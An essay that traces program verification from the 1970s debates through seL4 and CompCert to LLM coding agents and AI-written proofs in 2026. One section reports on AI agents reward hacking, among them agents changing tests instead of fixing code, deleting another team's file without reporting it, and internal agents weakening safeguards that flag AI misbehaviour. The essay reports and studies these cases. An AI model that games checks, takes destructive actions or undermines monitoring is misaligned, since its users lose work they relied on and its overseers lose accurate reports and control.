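De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that program verification was "bound to fail". In their account, mathematicians come to trust a theorem as they read its proof, explain it to each other, use the theorem and generalise it. Publication isn't enough, since many published proofs turn out to be wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map stood for eleven years before someone found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would ever read, discuss or build on a program verification in this way, because it would be long, shallow and extremely dull. They imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line program, gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED", and can only take the result on faith.

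They also doubted that verification could scale from small algorithms to real systems. An algorithm's specification is short and may stay the same for centuries, whereas the French national railway's payroll had more than 3,000 pay rates, and such rules keep changing. They saw no reason to think a proof would carry over to a program that differed by a single line. Nobody had yet verified a working system, such as a COBOL program that printed real cheques. They concluded that even if someone built an automatic verifier, "the message will never read 'VERIFIED,'" because any real program would be too complex to be perfect.

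In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer objected on different grounds. He argued that a proof can only be about a program as an abstract object, while people depend on the physical machine that runs it, and no proof can guarantee what that machine will do.

McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, replied to both papers and complained that neither had examined the verification literature in any detail. He pointed out that the proof checker is a single program, so people can examine it very carefully. This is a good answer to the argument about unread proofs, because people who have good reason to trust the checker need to read the specification but not the 20,000 lines. It does not answer the argument about long and changing specifications.

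McCarthy accepted much of Fetzer's premise, because the machine, the compiler and the rest of the trusted base can all be faulty. But he thought we would be much better off if programs usually went wrong because the machine failed. He regarded verification as a branch of applied mathematics, and held that proving a program's effects on the world, as opposed to its outputs, requires a theory of that world. On this view, Fetzer's objection applies equally to an engineer's calculation that a bridge will stand. The objection is a good reason to list the assumptions behind a proof, as the seL4 team did, but not to go without the proof.

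McCarthy also asked whether the field should give up, since verification was not a widely used commercial technique "after almost 30 years". He answered that many scientific and engineering problems had taken much longer, and that the field was making reasonable progress. He joked that someone could have called aeroplanes toys because they still couldn't cross the Atlantic thirty years after the Wright brothers' first flight. Alcock and Brown flew across it in 1919, sixteen years after the Wrights' flight, so aviation is a poor precedent for a technique that was not in wide commercial use after almost thirty. McCarthy predicted that many contracts for programs would one day require computer-aided verification of at least some of the specification. He set no date, so this forecast can't have failed yet.

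### Reliable without proof

Meanwhile, software had improved by other means. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, recalled that twenty years earlier it had been reasonable to expect errors to limit the size of programs. Professionally written code contained roughly one to ten errors per thousand lines, or at least 10,000 in a program of ten million lines. Yet telephone exchanges were running continuously on tens of millions of lines. Of the several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers, only about ten were due to software errors, according to one analysis.

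Hoare concluded that the problem of program correctness had turned out "far less serious than predicted". He mainly credited careful management, design reviews, testing, and the steady removal of errors from products already in use. This was puzzling, because tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. One of his explanations was that tests mainly check the people and methods that produce the code. Programmers who keep failing them get less demanding work. He also compared bugs to two kinds of mosquito, one that bites immediately and a more numerous kind that hardly ever bites. Debugging removes the first kind, and users can live comfortably with the second.

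In 2009 Hoare wrote that he had been "spectacularly wrong" about testing, and that his basic mistake had been to set proof in opposition to it. But by then his reassuring picture had a problem too, because bugs that ordinary users almost never trigger can still do harm when hackers go looking for them. Hoare had wondered for years what would persuade industry to take verification seriously. The general belief was that a fatal accident would, but that never happened. When a software error destroyed the Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight in 1996, the managers responded by testing more. Internet attacks, with an estimated cost of $4 billion for each major shutdown, finally got the software industry interested, because no reasonable testing strategy could find all the flaws that attackers exploited.

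### A challenge with a deadline

In *The Verifying Compiler* (2003), Hoare proposed that researchers around the world work together to build the kind of tool King had described. He listed it among past challenges in computing as "abandoned in 1970s". He believed that most of the obstacles had since become less severe because machines were faster, proof tools were better, and there were many open-source programs worth verifying.

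Unlike McCarthy, Hoare said what would count as success. A verifying compiler would be a standard part of a widely used programming toolset. Researchers would have used it to check the security and structural soundness of millions of lines of open-source software, with more substantial proofs for the critical parts, removing thousands of errors. In the longer term, he looked forward to ordinary commercial software with an 80% chance of needing no corrections in its first ten years.

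In 2005 he wrote that he hoped to meet the challenge within fifty years of King's dissertation and that "we only have fifteen years left to do it", which set a deadline of about 2020. Hoare and Misra (2005), in *Verified software*, allowed more time. Their project would take fifteen years but might not start for another five, so its results were due by about 2025. They proposed a simple measure, a million lines of verified code, and estimated that the work would take over a thousand person-years. The code was to include programs of up to 100,000 lines, and the proofs could range from the absence of one type of error to complete correctness.

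*The Verified Software Initiative* (Shankar, 2007) set out a plan for the project that would begin with pilot studies and finish, in years eleven to fifteen, with a verified LAMP stack, the combination of operating system, web server, database and programming language behind much of the web. The project would count as a success "when verified software begins to drive out its unverified counterpart".

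### seL4 and CompCert

Earlier attempts to verify operating-system kernels had fallen short. In the late 1970s a team at UCLA spent five person-years on a secure version of Unix and finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs. The simplifications that made verification feasible also made the kernel about ten times slower. The first completed proof of a kernel's code, for a system called KIT, covered just 320 lines of artificial assembly language.

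The team behind the seL4 kernel finished its main proof in 2009. According to Klein (2009), the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covered about 7,500 of them, leaving out the start-up code. The proof was 200,000 lines long and was checked by the proof assistant Isabelle. The team described the kernel at three levels: an abstract specification, a more detailed version that a computer could run, and the C code. They proved that every step the C code can take matches a step in the detailed version, and that every step in that version matches one in the abstract specification. If the team's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never gets stuck in a loop, and always does what the abstract specification says.

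As with small programs, much of the difficulty was in finding invariants. The team needed more than 150. One is that if an object in the kernel refers to another, the first can be found from the second. This lets the kernel delete an object without leaving behind references to it. Establishing invariants took 80% of the effort in the first of the two stages.

Early use of the kernel had uncovered 16 defects in the code, and verification then found another 144. Many were simple typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of proof over testing, since only a few internal projects had used the kernel by then, but it still shows that verification can find many defects in code that seems to work.

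The proof took about 20 person-years. Nine of these went into tools and methods that others could reuse, and Klein expected that a proof for a similar kernel would take six. Writing the kernel, including a prototype, had taken 2.2 person-years.

This proof refuted the prediction that the message would never read "VERIFIED". Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, notes that a printout of the proof would make a stack about half a metre high. Presumably almost nobody has read it all, as De Millo and colleagues would have expected. They were also partly right to doubt that proofs could carry over to modified programs. The proof did carry over when one simple system call was added, which took a day of programming and less than a week of work on the proof. But another new feature, which changed less than 5% of the code, broke many invariants and took about a person-year to verify again.

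CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy, took much less effort. Leroy used the proof assistant Rocq to prove that the machine-level program CompCert produces behaves as the original C program does. The whole development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, of which around 6,000 were the compiler itself. Programs compiled with CompCert ran only 12% slower than those compiled with GCC, a popular unverified compiler, at its second optimisation level. The first version left some stages unverified, including the one that reads the C code.

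One reason the proof took so little effort is that a compiler has an unusually clear specification: its output should do the same thing as its input. Leroy also avoided some of the hardest proofs. A compiler has to decide which variables can share the processor's few fast storage slots, and two variables in use at the same time must not share one. The method CompCert uses to find a good arrangement is difficult to prove correct, so Leroy left it unproved. Instead, a small verified program checks each arrangement, because checking an answer is easier than finding one, as with proof assistants. If the checker finds a clash, the compiler stops.

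Hoare and Misra's estimate of over a thousand person-years for a million lines was quite realistic, at least for code designed with proof in mind. At the rate of the first seL4 proof, that much code would take about 2,300 person-years, and at the rate Klein expected for the next kernel, about 700.

### What existed by about 2020

Verified software grew steadily after 2009. Klein, Andronick and colleagues extended the seL4 proofs to the binary code that the processor runs, so users no longer had to trust the C compiler (*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*). Klein (2017) also cited CertiKOS, which included verified concurrent code, and CoCon, a verified system for managing academic conferences. In 2016 Microsoft Research and its partners began Project Everest to replace the software behind secure web connections with verified versions that worked the same way (Ahman, Bhargavan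 and colleagues, *Project Everest*).

However, the challenge failed by Hoare's own test. No verifying compiler had become a standard tool for ordinary programmers by 2020. Nobody had produced a verified LAMP stack by 2022, when Shankar's fifteen years ended, and verified software had not begun to displace unverified software, except perhaps in a few niches such as cryptography. It is harder to judge whether the million lines were reached, because Hoare and Misra would have counted proofs that a program merely avoids one type of error. The landmark systems with proofs of complete correctness were about a hundredth of that size.

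Programmers did adopt weaker tools, such as static analysis, which scans code for common mistakes without running it. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, a blog post that borrows Hoare's title, Regehr observes that industry widely uses static analysis but has not adopted correctness proofs "at all" as a mainstream method. Twenty years after Hoare's challenge, *Co Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness*, an article distributed by the toolmaker AdaCore, reported that "a few companies like NVIDIA" were proving their critical software correct.

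In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) attributes this mostly to cost. The seL4 proof took about half a person-day for each line of code, and perhaps a few hundred people in the world knew how to write such proofs. For most software, it was cheaper to fix bugs as they turned up, particularly since users bore much of their cost. Kleppmann expected the balance to change soon because AI was beginning to write the proofs.

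## What finally automated most programming?

Large language models finally automated most programming. They learned to write programs from the enormous amount of code people had already written. They start from a vague request and prove nothing about the result. Before they were developed, researchers had spent years finding out how much a machine could do with an incomplete specification.

### Examples and partial programs

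Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze (2025), in *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, describe a trade-off in which users have to specify more to get a stronger guarantee. Deductive synthesis offered the strongest guarantee but required the most from its users. From the mid-2000s, several systems became useful by requiring less from theirs.

One was Sketch, which Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues developed at Berkeley. The programmer writes most of the program and leaves holes for the machine to fill. Here is the earlier division program with one number missing:

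div(*i*, *j*) = if *i* < *j* then 0 else div(*i* − *j*, *j*) + ?

Suppose the machine first tries 0. A checker looks for an input that gives a wrong answer and finds 7 and 5, for which the program returns 0 instead of 1. The machine then looks for a number that works on this input and tries 1. The checker finds no more errors. The search is small because a person supplied the recursion, which would have been hard for a theorem prover to find. But Sketch usually checked inputs only up to a fixed size, so its result was weaker than a proof about all numbers.

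Syntax-guided synthesis, which researchers proposed as a common format in 2013, keeps the logical specification and adds a list of the expressions the program may use. For a program that returns the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*, the list might contain only *a*, *b*, comparisons and if-then-else. A solver can then try short programs one after another, and it soon reaches "if *a* ≥ *b* then *a* else *b*".

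FlashFill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, needs no specification at all. The user types a few results, and FlashFill looks for a rule that produces them. Suppose a spreadsheet has a column of full names and the user wants surnames:

| Full name | The user types |
|---|---|
| Alan Turing | Turing |
| John von Neumann | von Neumann |

After the first row, the rule could be to take the last word, the second word, the last six letters, or everything after the first space. Only taking everything after the first space also fits the second row. That rule correctly turns "Cordell Green" into "Green", but it turns "John Alan Robinson" into "Alan Robinson". The user has to notice this mistake, because nothing in the two examples shows that it is one.

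FlashFill could find rules quickly because it searched only a small language of text operations, but this restriction also meant that nobody could use it to write a payroll system.

### Learning from existing code

Developers train a language model to predict the next fragment of a text, adjusting it to assign the right fragment a higher probability. When the text is code, the model learns how programs usually continue. A function called "median", for example, will probably sort its input first. In 2021 GitHub's Copilot, built on an OpenAI model, began suggesting lines and whole functions as programmers typed.

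This kind of training avoided most of the obstacles that had stopped deductive synthesis. A theorem prover had too many possible steps to try, but a language model often puts most of the probability on one or two continuations. Nobody has to write axioms about tax bands or oil wells, because the model has learned about these subjects from textbooks, manuals and other programs. The code it imitates also tends to be reasonably efficient, so a model asked for a sorted list will usually call a standard sorting routine.

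Language models are also good at guessing what people have left out. If someone asks a model for cash machine software, the program it writes will probably record each withdrawal and respond sensibly when the connection to the bank fails, because existing software does. Balzer's SAFE system needed people to mark the grammar of each sentence, and it still sent offices their messages without punctuation. A modern model would be much less likely to make that mistake.

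But these are still guesses. A bank with an unusual rule will get a program that follows the usual one unless somebody mentions the difference. A likely program can also share the errors of the programs it resembles. Java's standard sorting routine contained a bug until 2015, so a model trained on code from before then might well have reproduced it. The derivation of the division program covered every permitted input, but a language model can produce a program without a check that it works on all of them.

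Later systems, called coding agents, also run their programs, read the error messages and try again. Developers train them partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, which often means passing automated tests. This removes many mistakes, but tests are still the evidence that the program works. Willison (2026) thought that two models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, had crossed an invisible line beyond which "a whole bunch of much harder coding problems open up".

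### How much AI systems do

By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude was writing more than 80% of the new production code merged into the company's codebase, as Ghosh (2026) reports in *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude*. This doesn't mean that Claude did 80% of the programming, because the figure counts routine and difficult lines equally and leaves out the work of deciding what to build.

Anthropic later proposed a more demanding measure, the share of its research and development that AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time and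 relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

OpenAI estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026):

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
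| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), says the company first measured success by having an AI classifier judge the outcomes of tasks and leaving out the uncertain cases. OpenAI updated this method for the November figures. It also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase could reflect better delegation as well as better agents. Because researchers choose what to delegate, the 46% figure applies only to delegated tasks and can't be read as a share of all research.

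The rates varied greatly with the type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second figure as a 75% failure rate. This is probably too harsh, because the 75% would also include tasks that an agent finished after a human stepped in.

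People outside the laboratories also took up coding agents quickly. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the number of active users of OpenAI's Codex agent grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who weren't software developers. Over the same period, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. These figures don't show how often Codex completed the tasks, though.

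### Passing the check without doing the job

An automated check is a partial specification, and an agent can satisfy it without doing what the user wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, an agent asked to make a failing test pass might change the test instead of fixing the program. Rich and Waters had warned of the same kind of cheating in contracts.

The security company Gray Swan measured how often agents do this. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

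Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a reward-hacking benchmark that covers 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Another new Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6%, and Faisal gives 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. The best results show that developers can make cheating rare, at least in these scenarios. But a model that almost never cheats can still make honest mistakes, which this benchmark doesn't count.

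Cheating also depends heavily on circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected one. This matters for the laboratories because one researcher there often runs several agents at once.

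Undetected cheating is hard to measure. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that detection usually relies on human inspectors or AI judges, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni therefore plants opportunities to cheat so that software can detect when a model takes one. OpenAI's success rates may be slightly too high if its classifier sometimes mistook a cheat for a success.

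Reports from everyday use suggest that AI agents also misbehave outside experiments. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 622 of them as destructive actions, 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified these complaints, and the collection can't show how common such incidents are, because people rarely post about an agent that did its job. A better-documented case comes from OpenAI, where two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

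So automatic programming arrived without the assurance that its early researchers had hoped would come with it. People can still try to add it by having AI write proofs as well as programs.

### The old forecasts again

Several forecasts that looked like failures in the 1990s look better now:

| Forecast | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| IBM's Fortran team, 1954: almost no coding or debugging | AI does much of both, but debugging has not gone away |
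| Simon, 1960: machines able to perform every function in organizations well before 1985 | About forty years too early for most coding, and still not true of every function |
| Waldinger and Lee, 1969: synthesised programs need no debugging | Wrong for the programs that AI now writes |
| Balzer, 1973: users describe tasks in ordinary language and the system supplies the computing knowledge | Largely right, with no deadline to miss |
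| Manna and Waldinger, 1977: programming will be among the last tasks that computers do well | Wrong |
| Martin, 1981: application development without programmers | True of many more applications than before |
| Makers of The Last One, 1981: no human will need to write another program | Still wrong |
| Green and colleagues, 1983: developers maintain large programs by editing formal specifications | Wrong about the method, since agents mostly edit the code itself |

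The sceptics have a mixed record too. Language models now come close to the "cocktail party" ideal, which Rich and Waters thought probably unachievable, but only for small programs. People still have to step in on larger tasks. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. Parnas's objection about missile defence has held up better. A model can guess what a cash machine should do because many exist, but it can't work out what a missile defence system should do in the same way, because nobody has examples of a future nuclear attack.

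Brooks's forecast expired in 1996, so later progress can't refute it. His argument is weaker than it was, because AI now also helps with the essential part of programming, by suggesting designs and identifying missing requirements. But his arithmetic still matters. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This is well short of the tenfold gain in Brooks's forecast, although the speed of AI progress is only loosely comparable with programmers' productivity.

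The prediction that programmers would disappear has been wrong so far. Gorelik cites an official count of about 1.7 million software developers in the US in 2024, and a projection of 15% growth over a decade. The narrower occupation of computer programmer had shrunk to its lowest level since 1980, but much of that decline came before 2019, too early for language models to have caused it. The 2024 counts also predate Codex, which OpenAI released as a coding agent in April 2025, so they can't show whether agents are replacing programmers.

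Other signs are ambiguous. Gorelik, who teaches computer science, sees fewer students wanting to learn programming each year. But the specialist in *Maariv*'s 1987 article also cited falling student numbers, and decades of growth followed. In OpenAI's November survey, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. That shows how highly researchers value the agents, but the question was hypothetical, and the 101 respondents work at a company that makes them.

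Gorelik expects human work to keep shifting towards deciding what to build, which he says no earlier tool took over. People may not keep that role, though. When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's researchers credited people, but they said Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. Even if it doesn't, programmers wouldn't necessarily disappear, because companies may keep employing people for work a machine can do if the machine is more valuable elsewhere, as Simon argued about stenographers.

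## Has AI made proofs about software cheap?

Proofs about software now take much less human labour. In 2026, small teams used language models to prove security properties of widely used programs, and people wrote almost none of the proofs. The computing is still expensive, and people still have to decide what to prove and make sure that the theorem means what they intend.

### Guessing with a checker

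Language models make plausible guesses, and a proof assistant filters out the many that are wrong. Suppose a model has to find the invariant of the earlier loop, which divides *i* by *j* using a count *y* and a remainder *r*. The model first proposes *r* ≥ 0, which holds throughout the loop but isn't enough to prove the result. The proof assistant shows that *i* = *y* · *j* + *r* is still missing. The model adds this equation to the invariant, and the proof works. The first guess wasted a little computing time but could not have led to a false theorem.

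Retrying can make a model that usually fails to find a proof likely to succeed. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 88% for 20 attempts and over 99% for 50. Real attempts by one model are not independent, and some proofs are beyond its ability, but it can use the error messages from one attempt to improve the next. Retrying helps much less when a model writes a program without a proof, because a wrong program may pass the tests, leaving no sign that another attempt is needed.

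Models can do very badly with only one try. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) gave six freely downloadable models one attempt at each theorem from a set of real Rocq projects. Three of the models never produced a valid proof, and the best succeeded 12% of the time. Many of the failures had little to do with logic. One model's answers broke off early 98 times, and another made 93 syntax errors. A model given the error message and another try would probably fix many of these.

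Finding invariants had also held back earlier tools. The programming language Dafny has a built-in solver that does much of the proving, but users often have to write the loop invariants and other hints. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to add these hints.

### A forecast from December 2025

On 8 December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream of software engineering. He expected AI to make proofs vastly cheaper. He also expected more demand for them, because people would rather have an AI prove its code correct than review the code themselves. He thought programmers might eventually not look at AI-written code at all, just as they don't look at the machine code a compiler produces.

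At the time, a specialist still had to guide the AI. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a post from the formal methods company Galois, likewise reports that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps independently, but its user had to act as "project manager" overall. Kleppmann thought the process could become fully automatic "in the next few years". He set no date for verification becoming mainstream beyond "the foreseeable future", so that part of the forecast will be hard to prove wrong.

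Kleppmann was a little too confident about the proof checker. He wrote that it was "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past it, and seven months later the false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture got past Lean's checker. But he predicted that the main difficulty would move from writing proofs to choosing the right specification, and the projects of 2026 support that prediction.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

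In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published the larger of two major projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of routines that other programs use, for example to read a file format. All 123 came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches open-source software for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see if it crashes.

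A fuzz test is already close to a specification. It consists of a short program, called an entry point, that passes an input to some part of the library. If the program crashes, there is a bug. The team kept these entry points but proved theorems about every input up to a size limit, instead of testing a sample. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that for any input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program exits normally without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error means reading or writing memory that the program should not touch, and an assertion is a check that programmers wrote into the code. There are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs below that limit, so fuzzing could never cover a noticeable fraction of them.

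This choice of property avoided most of the specification problem, and people had already written the tests that determine which parts of each library to run. The theorems are also quite weak, since a library for reading images could get every colour wrong without violating them. But ruling out crashes and memory errors is valuable because attackers often get in through them.

The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq. The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions took around 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. While trying to prove that software libraries were safe, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug, in the XML-reading library libexpat, could make a program write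 past the end of a block of memory. A failed proof helps find such bugs because it shows which case the prover could not handle.

The team also tried some harder specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard. The proof covers what the code does as well as what it doesn't do. In a task closer to the old hope for automatic programming, Claude wrote a new interpreter for part of the Python language, and the team applied a verification tool called Verus to it.

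The main proofs are about programs compiled for RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor, running in a mathematical model of Linux. The programs use musl, a compact version of the standard C library, which supplies basic operations such as comparing two pieces of text. Anthropic acknowledged that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM" processors and with a different C library, glibc. The proofs don't cover the versions most people use, but they are still good evidence about them, because most bugs in a library's own code would show up on any processor.

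Closing this gap is hard, as the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 found when they built a model of x86 programs in Lean. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) compares the routines that two C libraries, musl and glibc, use to compare pieces of text. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, including 4 jumps. The version glibc uses on Zellic's processor has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, because its programmers optimised it for speed. Even a trivial program runs this routine while starting up.

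Zellic and V12 proved a security property for one complete x86 program. The theorem assumes that the processor matches the one on their development machine, that every memory request to Linux succeeds, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. It also allows the program to crash during start-up, as long as it does nothing forbidden first. These conditions are reasonable for a research preview, but a reader would not guess them from the words "formally verified" alone.

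### Signal in machine code

Google DeepMind announced the second project, on the Signal protocol, in November 2026. The protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. Researchers had already proved properties of its design, but a program based on a correct design can still have mistakes, so DeepMind verified machine code compiled from libsignal, Signal's own implementation.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which people guide one AI agent as it writes specifications in Lean. A team of other agents then searches for proofs without help. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the specification that people approved. This rule matters because an agent that could edit the specification might weaken it to make the proof easier.

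The theorems cover the protocol's handshake, in which two people's devices agree on a first secret key, and its "ratchet", which keeps replacing the key as they exchange messages. One of the properties, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals today's key can't read yesterday's messages. Another, post-compromise security, means that after a temporary break-in, the conversation becomes private again once the keys have changed.

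According to VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026), the project took four weeks and produced ten theorems. People reviewed every specification, and the agents flagged about 1% of the proof code for human review. Chaudhuri and colleagues put the proofs at about 6.5 million lines. DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million", perhaps because the lines were counted differently.

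The agents found no new flaws in the parts of Signal they examined. This could mean that the code is good or that the theorems are too weak to expose its flaws, so the team put two long-fixed bugs back into test copies. The system proved that each faulty copy violated one of the security theorems. This is a good test for vacuous proofs, because a theorem that held for every program would have held for the faulty copies too. But the team knew about both bugs in advance, and two successes can't show how many other kinds of flaw the theorems would expose.

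The theorems also depend on the cryptography. Some proofs are symbolic, which means they treat encryption as perfect, so nobody without the key can learn anything from an encrypted message. Others are computational, which means they assume that particular mathematical building blocks are hard to break and show that breaking the protocol would then be hard too. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs consider only attackers with ordinary computers, while a symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the handshake against a future quantum computer. If someone broke one of the building blocks, the theorems would remain valid but would no longer guarantee that messages are secure.

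DeepMind verified a small command-line program, linked to libsignal, in which two users set up a conversation and exchange messages. It did not verify the apps people have on their phones. The proofs leave out group chats, key generation, the use of one account on several devices, and leaks through timing or power consumption. They also don't cover WhatsApp, which runs its own software. The proofs apply to one version of libsignal, so a later release would need a new proof or at least a new check of the old one.

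### How much labour did AI save?

A rough comparison is with the first seL4 proof, the best-known software proof written by people. It had 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, or about 10,000 lines per person-year. If the Signal paper's nine authors all worked full-time for four weeks, they spent 36 person-weeks, or about 0.7 person-years. For 6.5 million lines, that is more than nine million lines per person-year, roughly 900 times the seL4 rate.

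This ratio exaggerates the gain in several ways. More lines of proof can mean that the same code took more work to verify, and AI-written proofs are long. Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*, puts the code that DeepMind analysed at 560 kilobytes. Each instruction on this type of processor takes four bytes, so the code has at most about 140,000 instructions, with around 46 lines of proof for each. The seL4 proof had 23 lines for each line of C, and a compiler usually turns one line of C into several instructions, so seL4 needed far fewer lines of proof per instruction.

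The two teams also proved different things. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does everything its specification requires, while DeepMind proved selected security properties. Nine of seL4's 20 person-years went into tools and methods, whereas DeepMind's four weeks may not include all the work of building its system and certainly exclude training the language model. DeepMind's researchers could also build on earlier proofs about Signal that people had written without AI. The number of authors is only a rough guide to how many people worked on the project and for how long.

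Even if the ratio is ten times too high for these reasons, DeepMind's researchers still needed only about a ninetieth of the labour. But the comparison covers only people's time. Google told *Wired* that the method needs a lot of computing power, and Chaudhuri said there was still "a long distance to go" before it could cover all the world's software. Proofs have become cheap for companies with few experts and plenty of computers, whereas the seL4 team was probably in the opposite position in 2009.

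### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

People who wrote proofs by hand spent years working with their specifications and had many chances to notice mistakes in them. An AI can finish a proof before anyone has thought hard about the theorem. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and mathematical models of programs. Tolmach and Klaus's employer sells help with this work, so they have a commercial interest in the claim, but their examples are good.

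The database etcd stores several copies of its data and keeps them consistent using a published method called Raft. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how etcd implements Raft. Claude returned essentially the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd's code, so proving a theorem about it would have revealed almost nothing about the database.

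Anthropic and DeepMind avoided this mistake by working directly on compiled code, which is enough if the model of the processor is right. Another approach is to test a model of the program against the program itself. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents rewrite CPython, the program that runs most Python code, in Lean one function at a time. The Lean versions have to include awkward details, such as the way some numbers in C wrap around to zero when they pass their maximum. The agents ran each Lean version and the real function on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything, and a second agent then reviewed the work.

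By November 2026 this project had covered 16% of CPython with 613,318 lines of Lean. It led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that could crash Python or corrupt its memory. The theorems are about the copies, and agreement on tens of thousands of inputs makes a copy credible but doesn't prove that it matches the original. The bug reports don't depend on that match, because anyone can check them by running the real program.

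A specification can also go wrong when it assumes something impossible. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI that had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x* + 2) = 51. The correct answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. But the AI declared *x* to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became a valid theorem with a vacuous proof that Lean accepts.

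Software can catch some vacuous proofs. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. The researchers added this check after an error in formalizing a formula from a mathematical reference work. An AI had translated the formal statement back into ordinary language and judged it faithful to the original, but a later review of the proof found that two of the statement's assumptions could not both be true.

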